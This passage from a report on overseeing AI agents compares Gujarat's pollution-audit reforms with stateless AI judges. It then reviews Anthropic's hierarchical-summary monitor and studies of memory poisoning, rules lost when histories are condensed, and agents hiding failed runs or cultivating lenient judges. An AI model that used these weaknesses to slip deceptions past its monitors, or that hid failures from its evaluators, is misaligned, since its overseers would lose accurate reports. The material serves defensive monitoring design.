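- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

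Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants in the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys. For airborne particles, they counted the readings that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Rechecked readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
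| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting this limit, but the rechecks found 59% above it. An auditor who wants to please the client has good reason to invent a reading just below the limit, because it passes without looking remarkably clean. A cluster of such readings is obvious across hundreds of reports but can't be detected from a single report, since an honest plant may also come in just under the limit. A company could check its research agent's reports for a similar pattern, for instance results that land just above the threshold for success suspiciously often.

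Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The four changes cut this to about 5%. About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the 0.21 figure, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

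### Why the experiment can't isolate the relationship

All the plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so this result doesn't prove that breaking the tie between auditor and client works by itself. Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these parts and had too few plants to test each one alone.

There is weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system, though none of it involves ending an auditor's relationship with a client. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, assuming nothing else changed at the same time. There were also tentative signs that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a recent recheck.

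Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new system, which a difference in skill can't explain. But plants in the old system had hired the firm themselves, while plants in the new system were assigned to it by lottery, so the relationship and the incentives changed together.

The old system provides a more direct warning about rotation, because it already barred any audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row. This is much stricter than the EU's limit, yet auditors still reported false results in 29% of cases. Duflo and colleagues didn't compare plants with and without the limit, so it may have prevented something worse, but it clearly wasn't enough to make the audits reliable. When a firm's three years were up, the plant could hire another firm with a reputation for leniency.

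The plant could get the same results as from a corrupt relationship without keeping any one auditor for long, because it remembered which auditors were lenient and chose whom to hire. The same can happen with memoryless AI judges. Suppose the team that runs the research agent also writes the judge's instructions. It tries ten versions, finds that some reject a lot of reports, and keeps the one that causes the fewest delays. Every call to that judge starts with an empty context, but the judge is still lenient because the team selected it for leniency. To prevent this, someone outside the team has to choose the judge, as the researchers chose the auditors in Gujarat.

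The four changes also depended on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and skipped the samples. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable if plants still chose their auditors. A company that adopts only the cheapest safeguard, an empty context for its AI evaluator, has no particular reason to expect results like Gujarat's.

### What a good name is worth

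Some auditors in the old system were honest, even though their clients wanted low readings. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the 17 audit firms in that system whose accuracy could be measured. Fifteen reported less pollution than the rechecks found, and for seven of them the gap was statistically significant. The worst firm understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no bias.

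Audit firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned 12% higher fees than those at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. The plants they audited also received 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure or loss of electricity, even after the researchers accounted for the pollution the regulator had measured at each plant before the study. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired trustworthy auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

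Such a reputation consists of what other people remember about an auditor. It gives an auditor who has never met a client a reason to be careful, since a false report could lose the auditor future work elsewhere. A newly appointed auditor in Europe likewise has no attachment to the client but has a reputation, built over years, to protect.

A fresh AI call has nothing comparable at stake, because it ends with the verdict. Its developer has a reputation, and so does the judge, in the sense that people can measure how often a given model with given instructions is right. A company should keep a record of this, because it helps people decide how far to trust a verdict. But the record can't motivate the judge the way future work motivates an auditor, unless the company uses it to train or select later judges. The company would then have to score accuracy against rechecked cases. If it scored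 the satisfaction of the people whose agent was under review, it would reward judges for pleasing those people, as the old audit market in Gujarat rewarded auditors for pleasing the firms they audited.

### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

Rotating auditors removes much less than clearing an AI judge's context does. An accountant who moves from auditing one retailer to another ends the relationship with the first client, but still knows how retailers inflate their sales and probably spots it faster the second time. A stateless judge loses what it learned about judging as well as what it learned about the agent. If it finds in March that agents sometimes hide failed runs in a separate folder, it won't have that information to guide its checks in April.

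The company can restore some of this without bringing back the relationship. It can add "check for runs in folders the report doesn't mention" to every judge's instructions, without identifying the agent that prompted it. This works only for lessons that someone can put into words and that apply to more than one agent. A person or a separate process also has to decide which lessons to keep.

The largest advantage of AI judges over auditors is that replacing one takes little time or money. If a new audit firm needs two years to understand a client, it spends 20% of a ten-year term learning, and would spend 67% of a term under Gujarat's three-year limit. This is a good reason for regulators to let auditors stay longer than the familiarity threat alone would justify. An AI judge can read a year of weekly reports in minutes and is cheap to reset, so a company can have a fresh one every week.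 The ten-year limit in European law is therefore no guide to how often a company should reset its judge.

The handover between AI judges can also be more complete. An experienced auditor knows things that never reach the file, such as which manager gets nervous when someone asks about inventory. Nearly everything an AI judge learned about an agent passed through its context as text, and a company can store all of that text. Deciding what to leave out is harder. Under European law, the new auditor gets the old auditor's reports, conclusions included, and is expected to be independent enough to resist them. For an AI judge, it would be safer to hand over the agent's reports and the underlying logs first, and to show old verdicts only after the new judge has recorded its own.

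Firm rotation also brings in people with different training and habits, who may notice something their predecessors kept missing. A fresh call to the same model keeps that model's blind spots. Switching to another developer's model is closer to changing firms, and it would take so little work that the company could do it every few weeks.

Human auditors also know that a successor will look through their files, which gives them a reason to correct a doubtful figure before they leave, even if they have grown fond of the client. A stateless judge has no information about a successor unless its instructions mention one, and that information cannot be assumed to change its verdicts. The company can still get some of the benefit by having a second judge reread a random sample of approved reports, as the engineers did with a fifth of the readings in Gujarat.

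AI judges would also make it easier to run an experiment that wasn't possible in Gujarat. A company could give the same set of honest and flawed reports to judges with and without a memory of the agent, and have either the agent's own team or an outsider choose each judge. Comparing the four groups would show how much leniency comes from the judge's familiarity with the agent and how much from letting the agent's team choose the judge. Duflo and colleagues would have needed many more factories, but a company would need only extra calls to its judges and people to confirm which reports were flawed.

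## Anthropic's hierarchical summaries: keeping the memory outside the judge

A company can make each AI judgment in a fresh call and keep the history in an external record that later calls can read. Anthropic built a monitoring system along these lines for computer use, a feature released in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the system in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025).

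### Summaries of summaries

The main example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases. Safety classifiers usually give each interaction a harm score, and a long list of low scores doesn't reveal that all the clicks landed on the same advert. Classifiers also tend to miss harms they weren't trained to find.

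Anthropic's system works in two stages:

1. A model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) and include images. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It lists the types of use, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

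The first call is a stateless evaluator because it receives one interaction and nothing else about the user. The second call receives the history but has never interacted with the user. It also rates how harmful the pattern is, and this rating determines whether a person reviews the case. The reviewer can follow the citations back to the original interactions, and Anthropic can warn or ban the user if the reviewer confirms a violation.

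The instructions define levels of harm, with examples, but also tell the model to flag anything else clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions hadn't explicitly covered.

### How well the summaries work

Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the use was harmful. A summary with minor flaws could pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these summaries, so the figures may not apply to later models.

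The second stage has no comparable figure. Reviewers first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they checked the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable, but this procedure mainly tests reports that suggested a violation. It can't show how many click farms the system missed, because users whose reports looked harmless didn't get the same check.

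The random sample is also better at testing a general impression than at finding rare events. Suppose 3 of a user's 300 interactions are harmful and the report cites none of them. A reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one.

A summary can be complete on its own and still omit a detail that matters when combined with one from another report. For example, the contradiction over the research agent's 500 test problems depends on one number in report 1 and another in report 9. If each number independently has a 70% chance of getting into its summary, the second stage receives both only 49% of the time. The method is therefore better at catching repeated behaviour, such as clicking, than a contradiction between two details.

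By February 2025, the most harmful behaviour the system had found, apart from people deliberately testing it, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic was monitoring people who used Claude, so these results don't show how well the method would detect an AI agent trying to deceive its judge.

Sumers and colleagues called the method early research and planned to extend it to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They used it alongside ordinary classifiers and Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many users. By 2026, other researchers were testing monitors for the same problem, including the cross-conversation monitor described at the start.

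### Storing evidence or verdicts

The company could have a fresh call summarise each weekly report and its logs, and another fresh call read the summaries every month. At 300 tokens each, a year of summaries would come to 15,600 tokens, which a current model can easily read at once. The company would then have to decide what a summary should contain.

The simplest record is a list of verdicts, such as "week 6: accuracy claim approved". But seeing this list may make a later judge more lenient or harsher, as in the experiments with old scores and refund decisions. The judge also can't tell from the list whether the approval was a mistake.

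*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) measured what happens when a memory keeps a wrong conclusion without its source. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. A note wrongly gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model gets a total of $55 instead of $46. Kwon then started a new session that contained only a short memory of the first, and told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong.

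When the memory kept only the $55, none of the models recovered the right total. When it kept the quantities and prices instead, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 recovered it in 99% to 100% of trials. Adding neutral filler to the $55-only memory didn't help, so the difference wasn't due to length.

With an empty memory, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. With only the bare conclusion in memory, Llama answered wrongly in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. A memory without sources can therefore be worse than none, though it was worse for only four of the eight models Kwon tested in free text. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either memory.

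That caution mostly disappeared when the models had to enter a number in a required field. Six models, including all four of the cautious ones, then repeated the old wrong total in 49% to 100% of trials. When their memory was empty and they still had to enter a number, they never entered that total. A judge that must answer "approve" or "reject" is in a similar position, so the company should let it answer "not enough evidence".

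Kwon planted the errors, and the harm was milder when models made their own. The sources were also short, whereas a year of training logs won't fit into a note. Kwon found that keeping the source stops working as a remedy when the source is too long for the memory. It then fails silently unless the note records that something is missing.

The research agent's record should therefore contain facts that a later judge can recheck, such as dataset sizes and settings, with pointers to the original logs. A fresh judge can then reach its own conclusion, which preserves most of the independence of a stateless judge. This is more complicated, because someone has to store the logs and judges have to open them. The company still needs verdicts and suspicion scores to limit appeals and to add up weak evidence over many weeks, but it can store them where new judges don't see them.

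### What disappears when a history is condensed

The record can also lose limits on what the agent may do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by many harmless tasks. The software then condensed the conversation to save space, as many agent programs do, before the agent received a request that would break the rule.

None of the seven models broke a rule while it was still in view, but they broke rules in 30% of trials after the text was condensed. Chen checked whether each rule was still in the condensed text, using results from five of the models and including trials with hostile content. The agents broke 38% of the rules that were missing and none of those that remained.

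How often agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which agent read it. In a comparison of three models, agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time when GLM-5.1 had written the summary, and 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude had. A company that tests only its judge could therefore miss failures caused by the summarizer.

Condensing in several layers, the method closest to Anthropic's, led to violations in 36% of trials, compared with 26% for a single summary. Chen studied agents that continued working from their own condensed history, whereas Anthropic's summaries go to a separate monitor and the originals remain available. The result is still a reason not to rely on the summariser to preserve standing conditions. When Chen's software copied the rules back word for word after each condensing, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero.

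Stateless judges have an advantage here, because each call receives its general instructions in full. But they can still miss a condition that exists only in the history, such as "in week 4 the company allowed the agent to use this dataset for testing only". The company should copy such conditions into a permanent list.

Repeated condensing makes the loss worse. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory, describes a memory that a model kept rewriting, which helped at first but eventually led to worse performance than no memory. For its monthly check, the company should build a new overview from the weekly summaries instead of updating last month's.

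Summaries can also blur the distinction between different kinds of statement. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent reading a condensed history can't tell a plan it made earlier from a fact it learned from its environment. If the research agent writes "we will rerun the failed experiments", a careless summary might suggest that it had already rerun them. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the original history while that history is still available, and removing anything unsupported.

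Ordinary software faults can do similar damage. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar lessons and silently dropped the count of cases supporting each one. A later stage needed that count to choose between lessons. The developers added an automatic test that compares the total support before and after merging. A company could test its record in the same way, for instance by checking that every week still has an entry and every entry still has a source.

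### Who can write to the record

The research agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, but it can still influence its contents, because the summariser reads what the agent writes. This gives the agent a new way to cultivate judges. A favourable entry from week 3 could reach 49 fresh judges by the end of the year, none of which has dealt with the agent before. Their errors would then be correlated, so combining their scores would help less.

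The agent may not need to lie. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents relied on how confidently a claim was worded in memory and largely ignored where it came from. Remarks lost their qualifications when a model stored them, and agents treated them as settled in later steps. This happened with all five models tested and didn't require an attacker. For example, "the test data is probably clean" in a weekly report could be stored as "the test data is clean."

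How often this happens seems to depend on the source. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites earlier research in which 55% of memory entries based on hearsay in conversations lost the claim's original status, compared with 7% of those based on business emails. Putting the status in a labelled field, such as "source: agent's own claim", instead of relying on a word like "reportedly" might help it survive condensing. But the judge also has to use the label. *Manufactured Confidence* found that agents ignored passive labels, and that instructions to distrust the memory only made them give up on deciding.

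An evaluated system could also deliberately influence the record, an attack researchers call memory poisoning. Ding and colleagues explain that a harmful entry can get into the memory during an ordinary interaction and take effect much later, so checking only the current input won't remove it. Chen tested content designed to make the summariser leave out a rule. With the most effective version for each of three models, agents then broke the rule in 65% to 100% of trials.

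Those rates probably overstate what the attack adds. Chen selected the best of several versions of the attack for each model and used only company-specific rules, which summarisers lose most easily. A long document containing no instruction to the summariser already led to violations in 40% to 85% of trials. In the main experiment, a fixed version of the attack produced violations 28% of the time, no higher than the 30% from ordinary condensing. But it made GLM-5.1 fail, which ordinary condensing had not done. These experiments also involved agents following rules, so the rates don't estimate the chance of corrupting a judge's record.

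Anthropic keeps its summariser's exact instructions secret to make attacks harder. A company could do the same, but an agent built on the same model as the summariser may be able to guess what it will leave out. A stronger protection is to have a program copy basic facts, such as the number of runs started, directly from systems the agent can't edit. The company can still store the agent's explanations, labelled as claims. *Manufactured Confidence* recommends that no single memory be enough to decide a case, and that a second source back up anything important.

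The judge could also write to the record. A judge's note that "the explanation for the missing run was weak" may help a later reader, but it can also pass on the judge's bias. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, stored answers chosen by an evaluator that preferred long ones, and found that a later agent using this store picked up the preference. This happened with one older DeepSeek model, but not with a newer one or in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of the 15 controlled runs. This is weak evidence that judges' biases spread through records in general, but it is a reason to keep judges' opinions separate from the facts.

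### Who reads it, and whether it includes names

If the weekly judge reads the whole record before deciding, it is effectively no longer stateless. The company can avoid this by giving the record to a separate monthly reader, as in Anthropic's second stage. Each weekly verdict then stays independent of the past, but a deception that depends on several reports may go unnoticed for up to a month.

As a compromise, the monthly reader could send the weekly judge a question without explaining the reasons for it. It might ask, "Did training use any of the 500 problems listed in this file?" The judge can answer from the current logs without seeing old verdicts. The question still hints that something may be wrong, so the company could mix in similar questions about agents that nobody suspects.

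A judge that is given the right information may still not use it. Ding and colleagues describe research in which agents recalled a user's earlier correction but still violated it most of the time. The company should therefore require the judge to answer each question separately and cite the evidence for each answer.

The research agent shouldn't be able to read the record either. If it knew which details the summaries included, it could hide a deception in the ones they left out. It needs to know why the judge rejected a report so that it can correct honest mistakes, but the company can explain this without showing it the rest of the record.

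Removing the agent's name may reduce favouritism between copies of a model, but if every identifier were removed, no one could tell which reports came from the same agent. The company can give each agent a permanent code name in the record and withhold it from the weekly judge. The monthly reader can then connect the reports without learning which model wrote them.

A code name also hides useful information. If a certain model often misreads its own test results, a reader given only the code name can't look for that fault unless the company has the reader check every agent for it.

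### When an entry should expire

Some entries stop being useful when the thing they describe changes, rather than after a fixed time. Suppose a judge checks the agent's scoring program in week 6 and finds it correct, and the agent changes the program in week 20. The record is still accurate, but it is no longer a reason to trust the agent's scores. A six-month expiry date would keep the entry for too long, while a four-week limit would have made the company repeat the check several times before the program changed.

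*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) proposes recording what each verdict depends on and consulting that record later. In its main test, this method was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. To get this saving, whoever writes an entry has to record the reasons for the verdict. An entry about the scoring program would include the version the judge checked, and a simple script could mark the entry as out of date when the version changed.

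Expiry limits how long an old dispute or a favourable entry can affect a judge, so it restores part of the protection a memoryless judge provides. It also removes evidence of slow changes and lets a patient agent wait for entries to expire. The company can reduce these problems by showing the weekly judge only current entries while letting the monthly reader see older ones too.

If a company deletes its bulky logs after three months but keeps the short summaries for years, every old summary becomes a conclusion without a source, as in Kwon's experiment. If the company has to delete the logs, it should first copy the facts needed to recheck important conclusions, or delete those conclusions as well.

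### What the record costs

Reading summaries costs little. Even if the company rebuilt the overview weekly instead of monthly, the model would read only about 413,000 tokens of summaries a year. More elaborate memory systems may not be worth the money. Ding and colleagues cite a comparison in which plain retrieval, which searches stored text, matched the best accuracy at less than an eighth of the most expensive system's total cost. Keeping the original logs takes more space, and the company also has to pay for the calls that summarise and check them.

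Privacy is a more difficult problem. Sumers and colleagues argue that having people read traffic no classifier had flagged would raise privacy concerns, and that summaries let reviewers look only at the cases that seem worrying. But a reviewer can learn a great deal about a person in a few minutes from a report on hundreds of interactions. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations. A research agent's logs could also contain passwords, colleagues' names or data about study participants.

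The best records for checking a judge are often the most sensitive, because they contain exact evidence. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) warns that retrieving exact histories can leak more private information, and recommends access controls, redaction and limits on how long data is kept. Redaction can conflict with oversight. Removing participants' names rarely affects a judge's work, but removing their answers could make a result impossible to check.

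Deletion is hard because information from one log may survive in several summaries and search indexes. Ding and colleagues also point out a conflict between the right to have data erased and logs that nobody can alter. Such logs protect against an agent hiding its failures, but they make it impossible to meet a legitimate request to remove someone's data. One way to handle this is to let a few authorised people delete an entry's contents while keeping its number, the date and the reason for the deletion.

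Finally, people have to review what the system flags. Suppose a company has 100 research agents and the system produces one overview per agent each month. If it flags 5% of the 1,200 overviews a year and each case takes three hours, staff will spend 180 hours a year on reviews. Reading all 5,200 weekly reports for half an hour each would take 2,600 hours. The saving depends on the system flagging the right cases, so staff should spend some of the time saved checking overviews it didn't flag.

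Correcting the record also takes work. A false entry can affect every judge that reads it, whereas a mistake by a stateless judge without a record affects one verdict. The company therefore needs to log which entries each judge used so it can find and repeat the affected judgments. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed included any way to undo the effects of bad stored information.
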